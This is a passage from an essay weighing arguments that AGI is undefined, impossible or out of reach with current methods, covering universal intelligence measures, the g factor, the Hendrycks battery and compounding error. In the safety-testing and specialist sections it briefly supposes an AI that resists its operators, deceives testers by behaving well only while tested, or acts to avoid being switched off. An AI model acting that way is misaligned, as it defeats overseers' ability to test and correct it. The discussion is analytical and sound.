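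We can also show by counting that few rules have a pattern. Suppose a rule gives a yes-or-no answer in each of 1,000 cases. Listing its answers takes 1,000 bits, so there are 2^1000 possible rules. There are so few short programs that less than one in a thousand of these rules can be written as a program at least 11 bits shorter than the list. The rest have almost no pattern, and the only way to learn them is to memorise them. LeCun makes a similar point himself when he tells Manyika that, on any measure of complexity, almost everything is random.

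This greatly weakens his argument from the fact that people can represent only a tiny fraction of all functions. Nearly all the others are arbitrary lists that no machine could learn either, except by rote, and that nobody would want to learn. If performance averaged over all functions were the right test of a mind, neither Carlsen nor SAI would be better at solving problems than someone who chose every move by tossing a coin.

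Goldfeder and colleagues make a version of the argument based on energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it. This assumes that the system divides its energy evenly and that learning one task doesn't help with another. But a child who learns to read gets better at history, cookery and engine repair. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they have a common structure, but warn that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

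The theorem therefore rules out a system that outperforms the others on average across every possible task, weighted equally. Hassabis doesn't claim that such a system could exist, and neither does anyone who defines AGI by the tasks people can do. Those tasks are a selection from all possible tasks, as are the tasks in the definition of SAI.

### Two ways to measure generality

Even a definition that covers every computable task can escape the theorem if it doesn't count the tasks equally. Shane Legg, who proposed the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter gave such a definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they say that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

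Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The sum runs over all computable environments, and the result, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

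Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment described by a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs a 20-bit program. As a result, an agent that can spot simple patterns will score well even if it fails in most complex environments.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as unfeasible, because no system with finite resources could be very good in every computable environment. But the formula is a scale, which can be useful even if no system gets near the top.

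Two better objections are that no program can calculate K(μ) for every environment and that the scores depend on the choice of programming language. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the first problem is one reason the formula is hard to turn into a practical test. The second arises because an environment that takes a short program in one language may take a long one in another. If a language's shortest programs all produced worlds that reward doing nothing, a machine that did nothing would score very well. Bennett (2025) points out in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that the right choice of language can make any agent come out as optimal.

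It is also unclear why simple environments should count for more. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification for the formula. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't obviously tell us how much to care about an agent's performance in a particular environment.

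In 2019, Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a given range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 5 million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Winning would count for little if a developer had written the winning strategy into the program.

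Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition of SAI is closest to Chollet's, though they object to his calling it general and to his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. Bennett describes Chollet's measure as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's. So the alternative to AGI that Goldfeder and colleagues propose has a good deal in common with a definition co-written by Legg, who suggested the name AGI.

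### Is generality always relative?

Legg and Hutter choose tasks by simplicity, Chollet by naming a range, and Goldfeder and colleagues by utility. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that some such choice is unavoidable, because a system can be an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. Unless these are specified, Majumdar says, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined rather than false.

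Majumdar's own definition has nine conditions. One, breadth, requires a system to reach a certain score on all but a small proportion of tasks. Others require it to adapt, transfer what it has learned and cope with disturbances. Majumdar argues that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks but not another. To prove this, Majumdar takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, then imagines a world containing only the first and a world containing only the second.

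The conclusion is surely correct but not much of a discovery. In a world that contained only chess, a chess computer would satisfy the breadth condition, which suggests that the condition doesn't capture what anybody means by breadth. The proof also has a gap, because one high score doesn't show that a system meets the other conditions, such as learning from earlier tasks. A better choice of system could probably fix this.

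Majumdar's proof doesn't support the paper's more alarming claim, that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy a system's generality. The proof moves some of the probability to a task that the system fails, and the amount moved has to be larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5 percent of tasks and a system fails on 1 percent. No shift of four percentage points or less can make it break the breadth condition. An arbitrarily small shift can do so only if the system already fails on the full 5 percent.

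Another theorem shows that if we can choose any distribution of tasks, the lowest average score we can give a system is its score on its worst task, because we can choose a distribution that contains only that task. Majumdar infers that no system could count as an AGI under every distribution. But a system that scored at least 0.9 on every task would average at least 0.9 under any distribution. This would be very demanding for a large set of tasks, but the theorem doesn't make it impossible.

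Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure could correctly decide, for every system, whether it is an AGI. That wouldn't prevent a system from being an AGI. Similarly, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but many programs do stop, and we can often prove that they will.

The paper's sensible point is that people should say which tasks they have in mind. But a property can be relative and still be real. How much fuel a car uses depends on where and how you drive it, so regulators measure it with a standard test. If one car uses less fuel than another on every kind of road, it is more fuel-efficient whichever test they choose. Similarly, a system that did better than another at every task we cared about would be more capable, however we weighted the tasks.

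If "AGI is close" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the tasks, then LeCun's claim that no intelligence is general is incomplete for the same reason.

### Without the word "general"

We can apply the elimination test to LeCun and Hassabis by barring the words "general", "universal" and "AGI". Both accept that no finite system could learn every computable task in a reasonable time, and that computers are far better than people at chess. Both are impressed by how much people can learn. Judging by their remarks at Davos in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), they even agree that today's language models are not a path to human-level intelligence.

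Above all, they agree about what machines could eventually do. LeCun told Manyika there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He called the rest "a question of vocabulary" and said he disagreed with the word "general".

LeCun and Hassabis may disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. In February 2026, LeCun said it was still years away, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, and The Decoder reported in May that Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years. Those statements are compatible, though LeCun has also called people who expect AGI in a year or two deluded. Timing is in any case separate from their dispute over whether people are general. The two might also disagree about how quickly people can learn tasks that evolution never prepared them for, but neither has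 made a prediction about this that the other rejects. Judging by what they have said, their dispute over generality is about words, as LeCun more or less said at the time.

The first premise of the safety advocates' argument was that people can build AI systems that match or exceed humans across most or all cognitive tasks. LeCun accepts that. His co-authors seem committed to something very close to it, because they require a definition to describe a system that could exist, and they think theirs does. SAI is in some ways more powerful than AGI, since it could learn to *exceed* people at any task they can do, and to do useful things they can't. Advocates could replace "AGI" with "SAI" throughout their argument without weakening it much.

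So the claim that no intelligence is general gives no reassurance about what machines will be able to do. LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS", yet he expects machines to outdo people at everything eventually. He has a separate reason for not fearing such machines, which is that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate.

### One generalist or many specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues make one claim that does not depend on the word "general". They think that the most capable AI will consist of many specialists, and that a single system that tried to do everything would fall behind. They say, for example, that the AI used to fold proteins should not also be used to fold laundry.

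Their best example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically to predict protein structures and which made dramatic progress on the problem. They also argue by analogy with evolution and markets, where organisms and firms suited to their circumstances tend to displace those that are moderately good at everything. Some large models already send different inputs to different parts of the network, which they take as a sign that even apparently general systems work best by specialising internally.

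That last example makes their claim harder to test. If a single model can contain its own specialists, a generalist's success is consistent with their view, and it's not clear what would count against it. A fairer test would give the same total budget to one model trained on many tasks and to a group of models each trained on one task. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, the single model should fall further behind as the number of tasks grows. If what it learns from one task helps enough with the others, it should keep up or pull ahead, particularly on jobs that combine several skills. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, says the reasoning of today's models keeps getting more general. That is mild evidence for the single model, but he helps build one, and his statement doesn't compare it with specialists on the same budget.

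The definition of SAI also fits poorly with the preference for specialists. A system that can learn any human task is a generalist at learning, even if each copy then specialises. A company could train one copy as a chemist, another as a programmer and a third as a negotiator, and together they would do the same range of work as a single system with all three skills.

How much this matters for safety depends on the danger. For misuse, a specialized system can be enough, as the drug-design program that produced poisons showed. Specialization might make it easier to restrict access, since a developer could release a system that folds laundry and withhold one that does chemistry. But this would help only if outsiders couldn't retrain the laundry system to do chemistry, and SAI is by definition good at learning new tasks.

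The argument about conflicting aims changes more. A system that resisted its operators would need to plan, persuade people and perhaps break into computers, and a program that only predicts protein shapes can't do any of these. If AI consisted only of such programs, with people deciding how to combine their results, this danger would be much smaller. People could also inspect what passed from one program to the next.

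Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to combine specialist AI systems into larger ones where necessary, and they favour AI that can model the world and make plans. If a program combines the specialists, it can use the abilities of every one it controls. Safety advocates would then have to ask about that program's goals, much as they now ask about a single AGI's.

Fast learning would also make safety testing harder. Testers usually want to know what a system can do before its developer releases it. If the system can learn a new skill in an afternoon, a test that finds no dangerous abilities may be out of date hours later, so testers would also have to find out what the system could learn.

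## The claim that AGI has no usable definition

LeCun objects to the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Other critics object to the whole phrase because they think it has no usable definition. This complaint can mean four things. The term may be ambiguous, with several separate meanings, like "bank". It may be vague, with no sharp boundary, like "bald". It may be value-laden, like "healthy", so that defining it involves judging what is good. Or it may be empty, with nothing it refers to, like "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

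We can deal with ambiguity by saying which meaning we intend, and with vagueness by drawing a line or accepting borderline cases. If a term is value-laden, we can state our values and defend them. We have to abandon a term only if it is empty, so only the charge that "AGI" is empty is concept denial in the strict sense. That charge is easy to confuse with the fact that, on most definitions, nobody has built an AGI yet. But a term can have a clear meaning before anything fits it, as "the first person on Mars" does.

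### Who makes which complaint

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that AGI is ambiguous and value-laden, since people who define it start from incompatible values and assumptions. Hanna and Bender's complaint that the term lacks a precise meaning is mainly about vagueness. Mueller, who called AGI meaningless, also called it "an emperor with no clothes", so he seems to mean that the term is empty. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called intelligence "a meaningless concept in and of itself", but he added that a frame of reference would give it meaning. His point was closer to Majumdar's, that claims about general intelligence are incomplete until we specify the tasks.

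The AI Now Institute worries instead about the term's use in marketing. It says that companies like OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and that it later became "central to their marketing efforts". A speaker in Tech Policy Press' discussion *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* similarly complained that the term serves as a story to advance whatever technology powerful people want. This may be true, but it could also be true of a well-defined term such as "organic", which has a legal definition and is still used to sell vegetables.

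*Unsocial Intelligence* warns that several skeptics, including LeCun, Heaven, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. For example, an argument that machines can't be conscious would refute someone who defined AGI as a conscious machine, but it wouldn't affect OpenAI's definition, which is about outperforming people at work.

### How the definitions differ

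In their 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collected definitions of AGI and of related ideas, such as "strong AI" and "human-level AI". Here are some of them, in simplified form:

| Proposed by | What the machine must do |
|---|---|
| Searle, 1980 | Literally understand things and have a mind |
| Nilsson, 2005 | Learn to do any of the thousands of jobs that people do |
| Wozniak, 2010 | Go into an average American home and make a cup of coffee |
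| Marcus, 2022 | Be as flexible and reliable as a person, and pass at least three of five tests, one of which is making the coffee |
| Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023 | Perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest people |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, in an agreement reported in 2024 | Generate at least $100 billion in profits |
| Chollet, 2024 | Leave us unable to devise tests that are easy for people but impossible for AI |

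The charge of ambiguity is correct, because these descriptions fit different machines. A robot butler could make coffee without being able to run a company. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone has made billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

*Unsocial Intelligence* traces the differences between definitions of AGI to a series of choices, such as whether the machine needs a body, whether it has to think like a person or only get the same results, and whether to compare it with one person or, as Bostrom sometimes does, with the combined ability of all humanity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that none of these choices is purely technical. "Intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Leaving out physical tasks, for instance, implies that mental work matters more, and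 may steer money towards some kinds of machine over others.

They say explicitly that they don't regard this as a flaw. They compare intelligence to health, which also depends on values, yet nobody doubts that cholera patients are ill. Values affect which tests we choose, but not the results. People can disagree about whether making coffee should count towards AGI, but once they agree on the test, they can check whether a robot passes it.

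One of the choices is whether intelligence includes the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. Many researchers, like Legg and Hutter, define intelligence by success in achieving goals, whatever the goals are. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that we could count judgment about goals instead. On that definition, the machine in Bostrom's well-known example, which sets out to turn the world into paperclips, would be rather stupid. It would still be just as good at making paperclips, so changing the definition wouldn't make it less dangerous, although building machines that can question their goals might reduce the danger.

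### Six traps

The 2025 paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is about whether AGI makes a good goal for AI research. It describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

1. *Illusion of consensus.* People use the same word and assume they have the same goal.
2. *Supercharging bad science.* Researchers with vague goals can run experiments that no result would refute. Some, for instance, have claimed to find "imagination" in a model without checking that it resembles the human faculty.
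3. *Presuming value-neutrality.* Researchers present political or ethical choices as technical ones.
4. *Goal lottery.* Luck or money, not merit, decides which goals researchers adopt, as when they chase the top score on a popular test.
5. *Generality debt.* Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight different notions of generality in machine learning, and most papers don't say which they mean.
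6. *Normalized exclusion.* The people whom AI affects, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals.

The first two are partly complaints about definition, so a better definition would help with them, but the others would mostly remain. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues more or less accept this. They consider the reply that researchers should keep the goal and improve the definition, and admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. They answer that the term has become so culturally loaded that it encourages hype "no matter how well or poorly defined" it is. They also say that privacy and fairness are contested ideas, and that this can be healthy. So their case is against organising a field around AGI, and someone could accept all of it and still expect machines to match people at every task next year.

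### The argument from *g*

The best support for the claim that AGI has no usable definition comes from the history of intelligence testing. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single hidden quantity explained the pattern, and he called it *g*, for general intelligence.

Psychologists look for *g* with factor analysis, a family of methods for finding a few quantities that could account for the correlations among many tests. In a simple version, a computer finds the weighted total of the test scores that captures the most variation between people. Suppose each pair of four tests has a correlation of 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The best total weights the tests equally and captures (1 + 3 × 0.4) / 4, or 55 percent, of the variation. If the tests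 were unrelated, it would capture 25 percent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual figure for people as between 40 and 60 percent.

The calculation gives 55 percent whatever caused the correlations. Suppose a mind consists of 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 400 of them. Any two tests will share about 160 abilities, or 40 percent of what each test uses, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.4. The computer will find the same *g* as before, although this mind has no general ability. Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of this kind in 1916.

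The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made the objection famous in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused believers in *g* of reification, the mistake of treating a statistical summary as a thing inside the head. Krakauer similarly distinguishes *g* as a summary from *g* as a cause. The summary is well supported, since different sets of tests produce nearly the same *g*, and it helps predict performance at school and work. Researchers still dispute whether any single capacity causes it.

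Gould was also concerned with how people had used the tests. American eugenicists used them to rank races and to argue for forced sterilisation. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres, a philosopher, connect this history to AI. They argue that much of the motivation for building AGI is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and that racist and ableist attitudes remain widespread among those who pursue it.

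This history is a good reason to ask whose abilities a test rewards, and who might suffer if people trust the result. But it is very weak evidence about what machines can do. Galton also developed the idea of correlation, and that is no reason to doubt that correlations are real.

Gould's objection also doesn't apply to most definitions of AGI, because they don't mention *g*. The *g* factor describes how scores vary together across a population, whereas AGI is about how much a single system can do. If every AI system got full marks on every test, their scores wouldn't vary and there would be no *g*, but those systems would be better candidates for AGI than any that scored lower.

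The objection does apply to researchers who look for *g* in machines and assume that it causes the machines' performance. Krakauer is more careful. He analyzed the scores of 39 language models on 14 standard AI tests as if the models were people sitting exams. Among the 19 models with results on all five of his core tests, one factor captured 90 percent of the variation. Some of that was because newer models are better at everything, just as taller children in a school for all ages know more words because they are older. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77 percent.

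He also found that the common factor was weaker among models released in mid-2024 than among those from the year before, and he infers that AI is diversifying and not moving towards AGI. He had only seven or eight models in each group, though, and he calls his results provisional. Even if the figures are right, the inference is doubtful, because the average score rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two groups, so the models were becoming more varied and more capable at the same time.

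### Two attempts at a definition

The obvious reply to the charge of vagueness is to define AGI more precisely. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale, modelled on the one engineers use for self-driving cars. They rate a system on performance (how it compares with people at a task) and generality (the range of tasks at which it reaches that standard).

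This makes performance much less vague but doesn't settle the range of tasks. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that the DeepMind definition asks only for "a wide range". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that Morris and her co-authors exclude physical tasks without explaining why. They also doubt that one scale can be best for purposes as different as comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. DeepMind's researchers seem to agree that something was missing. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris, write in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that "there is no clear framework for measuring progress toward it". They propose testing ten mental faculties with tasks developers haven't seen, and reporting a profile of strengths and weaknesses.

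Hendrycks and colleagues had already gone further and listed the tasks. They define an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists have built through a century of factor analysis. The list covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a score of 100 percent counts as AGI.

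| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
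| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

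Gould's objection has little force against the score that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Although they compare overall intelligence to the horsepower of an engine, the score is only a sum across ten abilities, and it would mean the same thing even if no single capacity lay behind them.

The objection about values is more serious, because the total depends heavily on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44 percent. If we counted only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, the score would rise to 90 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, that their examples are all in English, and that their definition leaves out physical skills.

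However, two conclusions hold for any choice of weights, so people with very different values could accept both. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no weighting can put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5 also scored zero for storing new memories, so it can't reach 100 percent on any weighting that includes this ability.

A sum can also hide a disabling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90 percent overall and still be unable to form new memories, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. They also warn that developers can disguise a gap, for instance by feeding a model a huge amount of text at once so that it seems to remember. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero, because at least one of its scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers an alternative to the sum.

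If people with opposite stakes used the battery to sort the same systems in the same way, that would be good evidence against the claim that AGI has no usable definition. Bengio and Marcus disagree about a good deal, so it's promising that both are co-authors. But people have to grade the tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to produce different estimates. A better test would be for skeptics and enthusiasts to grade a new model separately and compare their results.

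The published scores are also out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their project page still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so readers can't tell from it how close newer models have come to that score. Other researchers have kept using the old figures, as in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

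Still, the test battery is enough to answer the strongest version of the complaint. Someone can think it's a poor definition of AGI, but it isn't meaningless, because we know what a system would have to do to pass it.

### From "undefined" to "untestable"

Gebru and Torres draw a practical conclusion from the lack of a definition. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, they argue that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". We can set out their reasoning like this:

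1. Engineers can properly test a system for safety only if they know what it is for and the conditions in which it will operate.
2. An AGI would have no specific purpose or conditions, because it is supposed to do any task anywhere.
3. Therefore, nobody could properly test an AGI for safety.

If one also accepts that people shouldn't build what they can't properly test, it follows that they shouldn't build AGI. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work instead on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

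AGI is hard to test because of its open-ended range of uses, which the second premise describes. The word "undefined" could mislead readers into blaming the lack of an agreed definition, as Globaia seems to do by presenting the argument beside four conflicting definitions of AGI. People can test a thing without agreeing on what to call it. There is no universally accepted definition of a sports utility vehicle, but engineers can crash-test any car sold as one. And if everyone adopted the Hendrycks definition, a system that met it would be no easier to test.

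That premise is already true of general-purpose models on sale today. The same chatbot may give one person legal advice, write software for another and comfort a third after a bereavement, and its developer can't list every use in advance. If the argument works for AGI, it works for these models too, whatever we call them. It is also an argument that they are dangerous, or at least that nobody can show they are safe. So a reader who takes comfort from the idea that AGI is a myth can't get that comfort from Gebru and Torres. (Whether they and other critics think the harm could be catastrophic is a separate matter.)

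The first premise is too strong. People are general-purpose too, and we let them drive after a test that covers only a few roads. Testers can also look for a particular danger without knowing every use of a system. Hendrycks and colleagues define several dangerous kinds of AI separately from AGI and say that some of them may arrive before it. One is "Pandemic AI", which could engineer new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Testers can check a system for that ability whether or not it is general. But they can't sample enough situations to show that a general-purpose system is safe in every situation. This conclusion is weaker than Gebru and Torres's, but it's still worrying, because one model can repeat a mistake across millions of conversations.

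A defined task does not guarantee safety either. The drug-design program that produced poisons had a very clear purpose, and its users only had to reverse that purpose to get them.

Some safety advocates have also argued that there may be systems nobody can safely test. In *Science* in 2024, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for governance frameworks to address that prospect. Safety advocates usually worry for a different reason, which is that a capable system with its own goals might recognise a test and behave well until it ended. Giving the system a real opportunity to do harm would make the test more realistic, but also dangerous.

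The two arguments cover different systems. Suppose a company builds an AI agent whose only task is to make as much money as possible over ten years. Gebru and Torres's argument gives little reason to object, since the task is well defined, but a safety advocate would worry about what the agent might do to avoid being switched off. A chatbot that pursues no goals has no reason to deceive its testers, but they can't foresee everything people will use it for. An agent that could take on almost any task and plan years ahead would be hard to test for both reasons, even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI.

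## The claim that current methods will not get there

Someone can accept a definition of AGI, agree that a machine could meet it, and still think that today's AI systems are the wrong kind of machine. LeCun, for example, expects machines to match people in every domain eventually, but he doesn't expect language models to do it. These skeptics usually point to a weakness of language models and predict that scaling (increasing computing power, data and model size) won't fix it.

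### Small errors in long tasks

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and each new token depends on the ones before it. In 2023, LeCun argued that this dooms the whole approach. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that nothing can bring it back. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

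P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.01, the answer has about a 37 percent chance of being correct after 100 tokens and less than a 1 percent chance after 500. The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a longer job, such as planning a trip or writing a program.

| Uncorrected errors | 100 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
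| 1 step in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

The middle row could describe a system that errs on one step in 1,000, or one that errs on one step in 100 but corrects nine out of ten errors. Either way, it has about a 61 percent chance of completing 500 steps. Each tenfold cut in uncorrected errors allows a task ten times as long with the same chance of success, so the formula alone sets no limit on length. LeCun also needs to show that developers can't keep cutting the errors.

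The formula also assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that a mistake doesn't change the chance of later mistakes, and that a single mistake makes the answer permanently wrong.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that some tokens are riskier than others. They cite a measurement suggesting that only about 9 percent of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on text that came much earlier. These key tokens include factual claims and logical connectives, while the rest mostly follow from grammar and the nearby words. Suppose that only key tokens can go seriously wrong, and that each has a 1 percent chance of doing so. A 1,000-token answer then has 90 chances to fail instead of 1,000, and its chance of being correct is about 40 percent instead of 0.004 percent.

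That is a large improvement, but the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length if key tokens always make up 9 percent of the text. An answer ten times as long would have 900 of them and about a 0.01 percent chance of being correct. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by supposing that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing, because even a book may depend on a limited number of decisions. This is only a hypothesis, and it fits badly with their other claim that the proportion of key tokens is stable.

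Their evidence about correcting mistakes is better. In one study they cite, researchers asked a model each question several times and took its most common answer, which raised its score on grade-school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. This works because reasoning mistakes tend to vary between attempts, while correct attempts reach the same answer. It doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, since it gets the same thing wrong every time.

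One mistake can also make later mistakes more likely, which would make LeCun's formula too optimistic. He called language models "exponentially diverging diffusion processes", and an experiment in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) gives that description some support. Two language models often got the last digit of a multiplication wrong when they had to write out the whole answer, but did better when given the correct earlier digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so earlier mistakes shouldn't have mattered. One possible explanation is that a model that has begun a wrong answer continues with the kind of text found in wrong answers.

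*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this effect with a formula in which each error slightly raises the error rate at every later step, so the rate grows exponentially. If it starts at 0.1 percent and grows by 1 percent a step, it reaches 14 percent by step 500. The starting rate and growth rate are illustrative, since nobody has fitted the formula to real models.

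The assumption that a single mistake spoils the answer is the weakest of the three. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the compounding argument, which requires that later tokens never undo an earlier error. But models often correct their own errors, and one that writes software can run the program and read the error message.

LeCun's argument about compounding error is most convincing for tasks in which mistakes are hard to notice. A programmer's tests catch many errors within minutes, whereas a lobbyist who misjudges a minister in January may not find out until the vote in June. If compounding error is a deep problem, models should do much worse on long tasks like lobbying than on equally long programming tasks, and the gap should be larger for models than for people.

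### Unfamiliar cases and slow learning

Marcus instead objects that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, learn to handle cases like their training examples but can't be trusted on others. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he taught small networks to copy binary numbers, training them only on even numbers, which end in 0. When he then gave them odd numbers, they got the last digit wrong, turning 1111 into 1110, for example. The training examples fitted two rules equally well: "copy the number" and "copy the number but always end with 0". A person would assume the first, but the networks had only seen 0 as the last digit, so they learned to always put 0 there.

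Today's models are much larger, and their training data would include plenty of odd numbers. This makes Marcus's claim harder to test, because a model that answers correctly may have learned the general rule or may have seen something very similar. He can reasonably reply that new cases keep arising that nobody has written about.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, turn this worry into an argument that AGI is mathematically impossible. The usual theory of machine learning guarantees good results in use only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. They argue that this condition never holds for human behaviour, because people and societies are complex systems that don't settle into a stable pattern.

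Landgrebe and Smith explain part of the idea with a gamble. In each round, your money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a typical gambler wins about half the rounds, and one win and one loss multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 percent a round. Processes like this, in which the average across many histories is a bad guide to any one of them, are called non-ergodic, and Landgrebe and Smith say that human life is another.

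This shows that a model trained on the past isn't guaranteed to cope with the future, but not that it will fail. People also learn from a past that won't repeat itself, and they have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that human intelligence depends on the whole organism, which no mathematical model can capture. They point out that simulating a brain exactly would require specifying the state of roughly 10^26 particles. That may well be hopeless, but AGI as most people define it only has to match what people can do, and chess programs can beat Carlsen without modeling his brain.

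Their conclusion is also much stronger than Marcus's. If no computer program could ever match human intelligence, changing methods wouldn't produce AGI, and the first premise of the safety advocates' argument would be false.

Skeptics also commonly object that language models need far too much data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while developers train large models on trillions. The criticism is fair, but an inefficient learner can become as capable as an efficient one if it has enough examples. The inefficiency matters most where examples are scarce, as with a rare disease, a product released last week, or a feud between two particular colleagues.

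Models also mostly stop learning when their training ends. According to The Decoder, a panel of 24 researchers from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) identified this as a gap, along with weak long-term planning and the lack of a humanlike memory for events. GPT-5 scored zero on this part of the Hendrycks battery. An employee who needs help with the expenses form in January will have learned to fill it in by June, but a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are fixed will need the same help every time unless someone gives it notes.

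Developers give models notes and let them search records of earlier conversations. Finding out whether a system with notes improves as much in its first six months in a job as a new employee does would be more useful than arguing about whether this is learning or only a substitute for it.

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has tried to bring some order to these objections. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts them by what they say is wrong:

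- No computer could produce human-level language.
- A computer could, but it would take far too long.
- A language model could not learn to do it from a feasible amount of data.
- A language model could not even represent the necessary function.
- Producing language is not a computation at all.

He finds that surprisingly many arguments come down to the third. LeCun, for instance, complains that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that would let them predict an action's effects. But mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, so a network could probably represent such a picture. Whether training on text would produce it remains in doubt. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the capacity to represent things is not the bottleneck.

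Researchers normally find out whether a model can learn something by training it and testing it. One group claims to have settled the question with a proof instead.

### A proof that human behaviour is too hard to learn

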